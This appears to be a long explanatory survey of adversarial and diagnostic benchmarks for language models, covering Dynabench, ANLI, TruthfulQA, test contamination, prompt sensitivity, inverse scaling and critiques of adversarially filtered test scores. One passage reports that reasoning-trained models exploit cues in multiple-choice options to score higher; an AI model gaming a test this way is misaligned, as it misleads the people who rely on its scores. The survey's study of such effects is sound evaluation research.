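*Beat the AI*, by Max Bartolo and colleagues (2020), had workers write reading comprehension questions to fool a live model. Workers read a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, wrote a question and marked the answer in the passage. The model counted as fooled if the F1 score between its answer and the marked one was below a threshold. The models were BiDAF, which predates BERT, and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Writers took longer to produce a valid question when the model was stronger. Other people also did worse at answering the questions written against stronger models, so part of what makes these questions hard for models also makes them hard for people.

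The questions are still difficult for small current models. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families, with between about 4 and 30 billion parameters. Their F1 on *Beat the AI* was between 38.4 and 56.4 without solved examples in the prompt, and between 58.0 and 68.5 with about 40 to 55 short ones. Some of that gain may come from format alone, because F1 penalises extra words and a chat model with no examples to copy may answer in a full sentence when the reference answer is two words.

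DynaSent (2020), a sentiment dataset from a team at Stanford, labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The team included "neutral", which SST-2 lacks, so that models would not learn to find an opinion in every text. To compare two ways of collecting good examples, the team had some workers write sentences from scratch and others edit a real sentence from a product or service review until it fooled the model. The editors usually changed a lot, and their sentences were more varied than those written from scratch.

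For hate speech, Bertie Vidgen and colleagues (2020) hired and trained a small group of analysts instead of using online workers, because the judgements are difficult. The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. Over four rounds, the analysts wrote texts to fool the model, and the researchers retrained it after each round. In the last three rounds, the analysts also made a minimal edit to about half of the texts to flip the correct label, as in a contrast set. This made it harder for the model to rely on the habits of so few writers. The error rate fell from round to round, and the final target model scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests that Vidgen had also helped to write. The HateCheck score is more informative than the falling error rate because its tests did not come from the same rounds of writing.

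### Dynabench

Dynabench put all four tasks on one website. Its makers, from Facebook AI Research and several universities, argued that a fixed test stops being useful within a year or two and that researchers should keep collecting new examples against the best current models. A visitor writes an example in the browser, sees the model's probabilities and can inspect which words influenced the answer. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model.

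| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Reading comprehension | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues say these rates clearly show that language processing is far from solved. The rates do show that people who tried to fool the models of 2021 often succeeded, but not how often those models fail in ordinary use. Kiela and colleagues also warn against comparing the rates across tasks, because the target models and the interfaces people wrote in differed.

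The 33.24% rate for NLI probably describes only the fourth round, which had just begun. About 169,000 of the 170,294 examples come from the first three rounds of ANLI, where the overall rate was 9.52%, and some 1,000 new examples could not raise it to 33.24%. The fourth round used two target models with different designs to keep the examples from depending too closely on either.

This kind of data is expensive. Writing and checking an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI, according to each dataset's creators. The price should rise as models improve, because writers need more attempts for each success. Kiela and colleagues reply that a test that lasts longer may be cheaper in the end. ANLI has lasted well so far. Researchers were still using it as a hard test in late 2026, whereas GLUE lasted little more than a year.

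They also answer several worries about the method, with varying success.

One objection is that people trying to trick a machine will write unnatural text. Kiela and colleagues agree that the risk is real. They suggest starting from real sentences, as the DynaSent team did, and using ordinary examples alongside the adversarial ones for both training and testing. These measures reduce the problem, but writers are still trying to fool the model and can still produce text that a user is unlikely to type, such as a rebus about someone's initials.

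A related worry is that as writers target the current model's weaknesses, later models may lose abilities that earlier ones had, so that progress is cyclical. The proposed remedy is to keep every old round and test new models on all of them, much as programmers keep their old software tests. This seems right, and the ANLI scores show why it is useful, because the ranking of RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT changes from round to round.

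The changing test also makes results hard to compare from year to year. Kiela and colleagues point out that machine translation competitions have long used new test sets each year without trouble. New test sets work for ranking systems within a year, but not for measuring how much models have improved over time. The old rounds are again the best tool for that.

People can only write examples to fool models that already exist, and a later model may have weaknesses that none of those shared. Kiela and colleagues hope that a mixture of good current models is a reasonable stand-in for future ones, but admit there is no guarantee. Dynabench also worked best for tasks with a fixed set of labels or a marked answer, because when a model writes free text, somebody has to decide whether it was fooled.

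The platform grew quickly at first. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports 24 tasks, 5,595 online workers, 589 uploaded models and 559,229 examples. It also made adding a task much easier. This had taken months of programming, but now a researcher could describe a task in a short configuration file and automatically get the writing screen, the checking screen and the leaderboard.

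By then Dynabench was used for more than fooling models. New projects still included adversarial questions about images and hateful messages that use emoji, but the organisers of a large machine translation competition collected no examples there and used only its leaderboard and its system for running uploaded models. In another task, run with a working group of the non-profit MLCommons, participants uploaded training data, and the platform trained image-labelling models on it and scored them.

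### Scores on Adversarial NLI since 2020

GPT-3 (2020) scored barely above chance on ANLI when given solved examples in its prompt. Williams and colleagues thought doing well on ANLI might require radically new ideas. Most of the improvement since then has come from larger models and more training.

| Model | Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2019), large | fine-tuned on ANLI and other NLI data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | Nie and colleagues |
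| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | instructions only | 72.9 | 62.9 | 58.5 | Miralles-González and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024), compressed | instructions only | 79.8 | 70.8 | 66.1 | Miralles-González and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024), compressed | further trained on round 3 | 83.9 | 75.1 | 72.2 | Miralles-González and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 24 examples in the prompt | – | – | 66.8 (macro F1) | Perez and colleagues |

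The Qwen2.5 results come from *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference* by Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), who asked the models to reason step by step before choosing a label. With no training on ANLI beyond whatever was in its general training data, the 7B model nearly equalled RoBERTa in round 1 and beat it by 14 points in each of the others. This fits how the writers chose the pairs, since in rounds 2 and 3 they selected ones that RoBERTa got wrong, and nobody selected pairs against Qwen. The 32B model still did worse in each later round, which suggests that the later pairs are harder for models in general, not only for RoBERTa.

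Miralles-González and colleagues then trained the models on round 3 examples, rewarding them for correct labels regardless of the reasoning they wrote. This raised the 32B model's score by 4 to 6 points on each round of ANLI. In 2023, another group had reported a record on ANLI by training models to write explanations after their answers, but Miralles-González and colleagues got far lower results when they tried to repeat the work.

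Madaan and colleagues got similar figures for models not trained to follow instructions. Even the largest, Llama 3.1 405B (2024), scored no higher than 70% on round 3's development set when given solved examples in the prompt. Of the five NLI tests they used, ANLI had the most room for improvement.

These scores could be somewhat too high, because ANLI has been public since 2019 and newer models may have seen it in training. Madaan and colleagues checked the training data of two models they had built and found that nearly every ANLI example shared a run of eight word pieces with it. This is weak evidence that the models trained on ANLI itself, since its passages come from public sources such as Wikipedia, which would be in the training data anyway. The overlap also left too few clean examples to measure whether it had raised the scores.

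Small models are still far behind. In November 2026, Perez and colleagues reported results on round 3 for the six open models they had also tested on *Beat the AI*. Without examples in the prompt, the three models with about 4 billion parameters scored between 45.5 and 47.0, and the three larger ones scored between 60.0 and 61.5. These are macro F1 scores, which are usually close to accuracy when the labels are balanced, as they are in this test set. Adding examples raised scores by 2 to 7 points, but this slightly overstates the benefit because it compares the best of many prompts with examples to a single prompt without them.

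Researchers still often compare new systems with RoBERTa's old scores, which are easy to misread. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns both sentences into lists of simple facts, such as "girl, is capable of, play". A model with 0.8 billion parameters then chooses the label from those lists and some general knowledge, without seeing the sentences. The system scored 48.0% in round 2 and 44.9% in round 3, about the same as RoBERTa. Matching RoBERTa in those rounds is a low bar, because it did almost as well without the premise. In round 1, where the premise had raised RoBERTa's score by 24 points, the new system scored 16 points below RoBERTa. The same small model scored 9 to 14 points higher when it read the sentences themselves.

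These newer models are all far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so 72.2% in round 3 is a poor guide to what the best systems can do. Madaan and colleagues observe that developers rarely report NLI results when they release a large model. ANLI is now mostly a test for small and open models.

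## Weaknesses of models that generate answers

An NLI test gives a model three labels to choose from, but people usually ask a model like GPT-3 or T5 a question and read the text it generates. The model can therefore fail in ways that a classifier cannot, such as repeating a common misconception or inventing a fact when it could have declined to answer.

### Popular mistakes and TruthfulQA

A model trained to predict text learns what people tend to write, including their mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given the model's training text. They expected such answers to become more common as models grew, because a larger model predicts its training text better. They also thought existing question-answering tests were unlikely to cover these falsehoods.

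Lin and colleagues' test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and dropped those GPT-3 consistently got right, leaving 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

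An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is true. The researchers therefore also rated whether each answer was informative.

| Model | Parameters | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, largest, told to be truthful | 175 billion | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
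| UnifiedQA (built on T5), smallest | 60 million | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |
| UnifiedQA (built on T5), largest | 2.8 billion | 54.0% | 64.5% | 19.1% |
| A person with internet access | – | 94% | – | 87% |

In all four model families that Lin and colleagues tested, the largest model was generally less truthful than the smallest. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small GPT-3 gave a rambling answer about glass reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Part of this trend comes from the scoring, because small models often avoided false statements by giving no useful answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher for the largest GPT-3 than for the smallest. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasive answers are impossible.

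Selecting questions that GPT-3 failed lowered its score, but this also does not explain why larger models did worse. On the 380 questions that had not been tested on GPT-3, the largest version had an average truth score of 0.28 and the smallest 0.38. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a family of similar models that were not used to select questions, also got worse with size. Lin and colleagues then turned some questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these. The original questions were therefore difficult mostly because of the misconceptions, not odd phrasing.

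The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's makers in January 2025, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even models that have only been pretrained seem to improve with size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was probably close to human level on the revised test. The paper attributes part of the improvement to later training aimed at truthfulness, because chat models score much higher than pretrained models of similar general ability.

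### Options that give away the answer

Grading free text by hand is expensive, so many researchers used TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which lists one true answer with four or five false ones. Lin and colleagues had scored models by computing the probability of each option separately. Later testers often showed a model all the options at once, which lets it compare them. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of the options differ only in whether they say "weed" or "marijuana". Since only one option can be right, a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song. A test-taker can also do well by picking the option least like the others.

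*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small classifier using these two tricks came close to the best scores of the time without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's makers responded with the 2025 revision, which pairs each true answer with one false answer. They chose a false answer that expresses the misconception and, where possible, matches the true one in length and format.

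They also argue that scores on the old version are probably still valid. Nearly all models did better with two options than with the old version's five or six, so the extra options do not seem to have helped them. This evidence is weak because a model that guesses when unsure is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or more. It could therefore do better on the new version even if it had used cues on the old one.

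The revised version has cues of its own. Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, including length, hedging and number of negations. Without seeing the question, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful feature. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, because the true reply to a question about a myth is often "No".

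Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, reached 83% by fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options alone. That figure probably overstates how much the wording of the options gives away, because a pretrained model may already know that an option such as "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is false, whatever the question. The six-feature classifier has no such knowledge, so its 68.9% is better evidence that the wording gives away answers.

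These cues may have done little to distort comparisons between models. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most helped their classifier until its accuracy was close to chance, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. The 14 open models they tested ranked in nearly the same order on the reduced set as on the full one (rank correlation 0.915). Training on the benchmark is riskier than using it to compare models. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full set got 26.7% right on new questions where the false answers had the features typical of true ones. Training on the reduced set raised this to 45.0%.

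Other tests have the same weakness. Chandak and colleagues' options-only method scored 87% on HellaSwag and 39% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Both offer four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. MMLU's successor, MMLU-Pro, offers ten, some of which GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The method scored 41% there, although guessing would score 10%.

A model may not use such cues when it can also see the question, but newer models seem to benefit more from the answer options than older ones did. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options, and finds that models trained to reason at length are especially good at exploiting the options.

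Chandak and colleagues recommend hiding the options in multiple-choice questions. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. They tested this on mathematics problems, where a program can check answers reliably. They measured each method's agreement with the program on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, while the new method reached 0.97, even with a checking model of 1.7 billion parameters.

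### Questions repeated from the training set

A correct answer in the model's own words can still come from memory. Researchers had fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 to answer factual questions without consulting documents, and it did surprisingly well. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) checked how many of the test questions were new.

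They studied three datasets, each divided at random into training and test questions with no exact duplicates. For 1,000 test questions from each, annotators looked through training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. The annotators found a match for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, and for 33.6% and 27.5% in the other two. In a sample of 100 matches, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, the test set contained "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set contained "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

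The scores below are the percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions.

| System | All | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, a smaller text-generating model | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
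| FiD, a smaller T5 that first retrieves Wikipedia passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

Questions that appeared in almost the same form in the fine-tuning data make up 32.5% of the test. T5 got 77.2% of them right, which contributed about 25 (0.325 × 77.2) of its 36.6 points, or roughly two thirds of its correct answers. BART did no better overall than a program that looked up the most similar training question and copied the answer.

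Memorisation may not explain all of T5's fall from 77.2 to 9.4, because the questions with no overlap may also be harder. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are less likely to appear among them. FiD's results suggest that difficulty matters, because FiD could look answers up and still fell from 71.3 to 34.5. But FiD kept about half of its accuracy and T5 only an eighth, so T5 depended much more on repetition.

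### Test questions in the pretraining data

GPT-3 was not trained on these datasets' training questions, but it was trained on a large part of the web, which can contain the test questions and their answers. This overlap is called contamination. Brown and colleagues tried to remove overlapping text before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" checked, after GPT-3 was trained, whether overlap between the training text and the tests had affected the model's scores. It flagged any test example that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text, then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged examples with its score on the whole test. In most cases the difference was negligible. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it flagged 29% of the examples, and the score on the rest was 3 points lower.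 On the Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun questions, it flagged 45%, and the score on the rest was 2.6 points lower. The paper marked both results with an asterisk.

This method misses questions that appear on the web in different words, and many of the repeats that Lewis and colleagues found by hand were short paraphrases of this kind. It also produces false positives. It flagged over 90% of the examples in SQuAD 2.0 and two other reading tests, but when Brown and colleagues checked a sample of these, they found the passages in GPT-3's training data without the questions and answers.

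*Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) supports the first half of that finding with a different method. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and is low for text the model has memorised. The study compared the perplexity of test passages with that of old Wikipedia text, which the models had trained on, and with that of newer text. GPT-3 and three versions of LLaMA, a 2023 family of models, had all memorised passages from SQuAD 2.0 and two other reading tests to some extent, the larger ones more than the smallest. The study did not examine the questions, and memorising a passage helps a model much less than memorising the answers.

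Test makers now often keep their questions secret or replace them regularly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes part of its knowledge test and keeps the rest private. In October 2026, 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so publication had not visibly raised their scores.

### The same question with a different prompt

A fine-tuned classifier receives every example in the same format, but a prompt defines GPT-3's task, and small changes to the prompt can alter the result. On TruthfulQA, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions with the default prompt, 12.5% with a prompt that encouraged falsehood and 58.1% with one that encouraged truthfulness. Much of the gain from the truthfulness prompt came from the model declining to answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 points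 over the default.

Solved examples in the prompt have a similar effect even when all of them are correct. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a GPT-3 model four film reviews with their labels and asked it to classify others from SST-2. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%, close to that of the best fine-tuned models.

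One study found that a model prompted with labelled examples favours labels that are common in the prompt, labels that appear near its end, and words that are common in the pretraining text. The order of the examples can matter more than how often each label appears. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews as negative.

To correct for such biases, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and recorded the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give "positive" and "negative" equal probability. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the meaningless one:

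corrected score(label) = p(label | prompt, review) / p(label | prompt, "N/A")

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "N/A" and 0.6 for a real review. Dividing each label's probability for the review by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. "Calibrate Before Use" reports that this correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points and made it vary less between prompts.

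*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that the order of the examples in a prompt mattered for models of every size it tested. A good order for one model was often a bad one for another, so testers cannot solve the problem by agreeing on a standard order.

When a paper reports one score from one prompt, the reader cannot tell whether 93% is typical or the best of 24 possible orders of the examples. A comparison of two models may also depend on which one the prompt suits. Choosing the best of many prompts is a form of training if the choice relies on labelled examples. Lin and colleagues avoided this on TruthfulQA by not tuning their prompts on its questions. Reporting the average and spread over several prompts takes more computation, but it shows how well a model typically does and how much its score depends on the prompt.

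Later models were still sensitive to how a prompt was written, though the size of the effect is disputed. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details such as spacing and punctuation, and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points for a version of LLaMA-2. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring that marks correct answers wrong when their wording is unexpected. When they used a language model to judge the answers of seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, the differences between prompts shrank considerably. This objection does not apply to Zhao and colleagues' result, because they compared the probabilities of fixed labels, so no correct answer could be marked wrong for its wording.

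### Tasks on which larger models do worse

TruthfulQA prompted a search for other tasks where performance falls as models grow, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022, offered money for examples, and its organisers chose eleven winning tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) groups the causes into four kinds.

- **Memorised text overrides the instruction.** Asked to write a quote ending in "heavy" that begins "Absence makes the heart grow", a model continues with "fonder".
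- **The model imitates undesirable patterns in its training text**, as on TruthfulQA.
- **An easier task hides inside the real one.** If a question contains "not", a model may answer the question without it.
- **The solved examples mislead.** Each is correct, but together they also fit a wrong rule.

The third cause suggests that the decline might reverse as models grow. A small model cannot do even the easier task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task well and therefore gets the real task wrong, while a large enough model might do the real task. A plot of accuracy against size would then be U-shaped.

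In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose again on six of the eleven tasks, improved steadily on one and kept falling on four. Extrapolating from the contest's models would therefore have been wrong for most of the tasks. Users of a medium-sized model would still have encountered the failures, and its average score on easier tests would not have revealed them.

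*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) examines the length of a model's reasoning instead of its size. It reports tasks on which leading models of that year became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some of the tasks were simple counting problems padded with irrelevant numbers, which led the models to do needless calculations.

### The reversal curse

Some failures depend on the direction in which a model learned a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%.

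Berglund and colleagues tested whether this just reflects how people write, since web pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother far more often than pages about her explain who she is. They invented people and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Given a description, the model could supply the name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but only 0.1% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned even a weak link from the description to the name.

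The training method plausibly explains this failure. A model trained to predict each word from the words before it learns to make B more probable after A, but this doesn't directly make A more probable after B. GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so the failure is in how models store and retrieve facts, not in their ability to follow the logic.

Later studies have narrowed the claim without overturning it. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) shows that models can use a fact in reverse when a multiple-choice question includes both halves of it, but only if the training text named the person first. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss the weakness completely. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the problem by training models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse order,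 with names kept intact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a model write out inferences from each training document and added them to the data, which also helped. Both remedies add the missing direction to the training text rather than making a model infer it from the original statement.

### Confident errors in 2026

Current models repeat fewer popular misconceptions than GPT-3 did, but many still give a wrong answer when they could say that they do not know. Ordinary accuracy encourages this, because a wrong answer costs no more than a blank. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall that reports such errors separately. Its "hallucination rate" is

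rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model got right, so it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%, even though it got only 20% of the questions wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

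In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer in 4% of the cases where it did not have the right one. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Gemini models ran at high effort and the other two at maximum effort.

The firm's net score combines knowledge and restraint by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, both as fractions, it is

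net score = 100 × (a − (1 − a) × h)

Carbon had a net score of 54 and Opus 5.5 had 48. These scores imply an accuracy of about 59% for Carbon and 65% for Opus 5.5, so Opus 5.5 would rank higher on accuracy alone. However, it gave wrong answers to about 17% of all questions, against 5% for Carbon. Under the net score, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

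Leading models did worse on this measure a year earlier. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in November 2025 only four of 40 models had a net score above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' net scores. The rise from 13 to Carbon's 54 therefore probably understates the improvement.

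## What a low score on adversarial data shows

When Artificial Analysis removed questions from its knowledge test because they had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. The makers of adversarial data go further and choose questions that a particular model gets wrong. A low score on such data therefore depends on how the questions were chosen as well as on the model's ability.

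### A test on which any model scores zero

Bowman points out that if a model sometimes makes mistakes, anyone can build a test on which it scores 0% by using only the examples it gets wrong. This is why BERT scored 0.0% in round 1 of ANLI. Bowman adds that models similar to the target should also do very badly on such a test, whatever their ability.

Suppose that model A answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, and that a test consists of the 500 it got wrong. Model B is also 95% accurate overall, but it makes 400 of the same 500 mistakes, so it scores 20% on the test. Model C is only 90% accurate overall, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it scores 90% on the test too.

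| Model | All 10,000 questions | The 500 that A got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% |
| B | 95% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 90% |

The weakest model ranks first because a model's score on this test is 1 minus the share of A's mistakes that it repeats, and its other mistakes have no effect. It is unrealistic to assume that the models' mistakes are completely unrelated, since a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for others. But C would still beat B even if it repeated 79% of A's mistakes.

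A careful person can score zero too, because some questions have no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would probably say no, but some people, including regulators, have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Bowman and Dahl cite an earlier finding that 20% of the examples in several NLI datasets were significantly ambiguous. Anyone who sometimes reads such examples differently from the majority will disagree with some of the official labels, and would score zero on a test made up of only those examples.

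Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He treats comparisons between models as a separate question and accepts that the examples help researchers understand a model's limits. Each confirmed error is real, but the score doesn't measure how common such errors are.

Bowman found papers that cite ANLI's results without mentioning how its makers chose the examples. One paper used those results as evidence that language models ignore negation. ANLI's writers did fool models with negated sentences, but its test sets leave out the negated sentences that the models understood, so the results cannot show that models ignore negation in general.

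### Rankings on filtered data

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of target model matters. They used 18 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, to separately filter the evaluation examples of four datasets. MNLI and SNLI are NLI datasets, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

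The filter was a modified version of AFLite, which removes examples that simple classifiers can label correctly from a pretrained model's vectors. Phang and colleagues filtered the evaluation examples with classifiers trained only on training examples. They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining examples. A model could therefore score above zero even on data filtered using its own vectors.

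Stronger filtering models left harder examples. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa (guessing would get about 33%). The ranking of the models also changed with the filtering model, especially on MNLI and SNLI. On the two multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

Chance may explain much of the change in the rankings. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. The rankings are no more useful if chance is the reason they change.

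When Phang and colleagues tested each model on data filtered with the same pretrained model, nearly all the models fell in the ranking, most by several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Chance does not explain this pattern, because random variation would have moved some of the middle-ranked models up. Filtering therefore partly selected examples that were hard for the particular model used.

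Adversarial filtering also selected examples on which people disagreed. Five annotators had labelled each of the MNLI and SNLI examples, and they agreed less on the examples that remained when the filtering model was stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the low-agreement examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for these examples and testing whether a model can predict what share of people choose each label, since ordinary accuracy counts only the majority label as right.

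### Four criteria for a good benchmark

Bowman and Dahl argue that choosing examples that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They propose four criteria instead:

- A good score should mean that the model does the task well across the full range of language that the task involves.
- The labels should be correct, and the test should handle ambiguous examples properly.
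- The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between models that matters.
- The test should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them.

Adversarial selection can work against the first criterion. For example, if the target model handles passive sentences well, few will end up in the test, so a new model that handles them badly will lose few points. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better". A developer could even avoid the target's pretraining data so that the new model makes different mistakes, as model C does in the example above.

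Phang and colleagues' results on annotator agreement suggest a conflict with the second criterion as well. Harder examples do help with the third. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of the errors, and so does a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that detecting the smaller rise takes about a hundred times as many examples. That seems too high, because scores near 98% also vary less by chance. The usual formula for sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a factor of about 12, so a harder test still needs far fewer examples.

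They would prefer to meet all four criteria with better ordinary data, but they see a use for adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool several systems and each system is scored by how hard it is to find valid errors. This would avoid the problem in the worked example. A person trying questions at random would need about 20 attempts to find one of model A's mistakes but only 10 to find one of C's, so A would correctly rank above C.

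### The case for adversarial tests

Using several target models makes a test fairer. Suppose the test in the example took half its questions from A's mistakes and half from C's. A would score 0% on the first half and 95% on the second, for an average of 47.5%. C would score 90% and 0%, for an average of 45%, so A, the stronger model, would again rank above C. But if B's mistakes were also unrelated to C's, B would score 57.5% and beat both, although it is no more accurate than A. A model that was not a target still has an advantage, so Phang and colleagues advise against judging how hard a test is by its target models' scores.

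People can remove many bad examples by checking them. Most of ANLI's labels are sound, so mislabelling cannot explain most of its low scores. Checking helps less with ambiguous examples, because a majority vote can confirm a label that a thoughtful minority would reject.

Dynabench proposes keeping the data from every old round, which also helps. A model might do well in one round because it differs from that round's target model, but it is less likely to have this advantage in every round if the targets differ.

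The examples that people wrote for ANLI also seem to be hard for models in general. Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. In round 1, about half did no better than guessing, while the stronger ones did much better. In rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat guessing, and RoBERTa, the model these examples were written to fool, scored well below chance. Being the target lowered RoBERTa's score, but the strongest models still scored highest. Phang and colleagues are cautious about this result because their 18 models included only two of the models targeted in their human-written tests, BERT and RoBERTa.

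Another defence of adversarial testing is that the worst case matters when errors do serious harm. Someone who wants to get abuse past a hate-speech filter can keep rewording a message until it gets through. If the filter misses 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it misses 1%, the chance is 18%. A determined person would probably do better, because they would learn from each attempt. An accuracy of 95% on ordinary messages therefore gives a false sense of security, and adversarial testing is the natural way to correct it.

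The most useful result is a measure of how much effort it took to fool the model, such as the average number of tries reported for ANLI. A model's score on a test made up of the successful attempts does not show this.

### Comparing difficulty for models and for people

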